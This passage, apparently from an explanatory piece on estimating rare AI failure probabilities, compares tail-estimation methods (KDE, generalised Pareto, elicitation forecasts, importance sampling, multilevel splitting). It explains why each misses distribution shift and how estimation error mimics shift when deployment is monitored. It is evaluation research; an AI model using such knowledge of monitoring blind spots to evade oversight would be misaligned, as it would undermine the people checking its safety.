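| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.2 | 8% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 50% |
| Normal | 0 | 92% |

For the other two input distributions, the choice made little difference. A user who can't measure the true probability therefore can't tell whether the assumed tail matters. Repeating the estimate doesn't help either, because five runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, while errors between tokens were often more than tenfold. The random steps seemed to work well, so Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates mainly to the assumed density. They also warn that some of the extreme vectors may not correspond to any possible text.

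### Why a tail estimate doesn't detect a shift

Each method fills the gap beyond the data with something different:

| Method | What replaces the missing data |
|---|---|
| KDE tail | The bump on the most extreme reference score |
| Generalised Pareto tail | A constant shape beyond the threshold |
| Elicitation forecast | A straight line through the ten highest scores |
| Importance sampling | Known input probabilities and a search that reaches every kind of failure |
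| QLD | Independence of two parts of the activation |
| Multilevel splitting | An assumed density for the activations |

The other assumptions, unlike the KDE's bandwidth, concern the rare events themselves. The company can test some of these assumptions on moderately rare events. For example, it could use 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 50,000, then run those 50,000 and compare.

None of the six estimates detects distribution shift, because each describes a fixed distribution. If the company calculates before release that a failure has a probability of one in 10 million, that number stays the same whatever users do afterwards. With importance sampling, the company could reuse its samples for a new input distribution by replacing p(x) in the weights, but only if it knew that distribution.

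The company can detect shift by comparing new outputs with the estimated tail, but an error in that estimate looks like a shift, as it did with the KDE's p-values. In the first example, a company that assumes a shape of 0 expects about 0.45 scores per million to lie more than 10 units beyond the threshold. If the true shape is 0.2, it will see about 41 per million even if nothing has changed. Like any check for low density, this method also misses new behaviour that produces ordinary scores.

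Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive. A value far above the forecast would be a reason to investigate. But 28% of their forecasts for dangerous substances were too high or too low by more than a factor of ten, even though the queries hadn't shifted.
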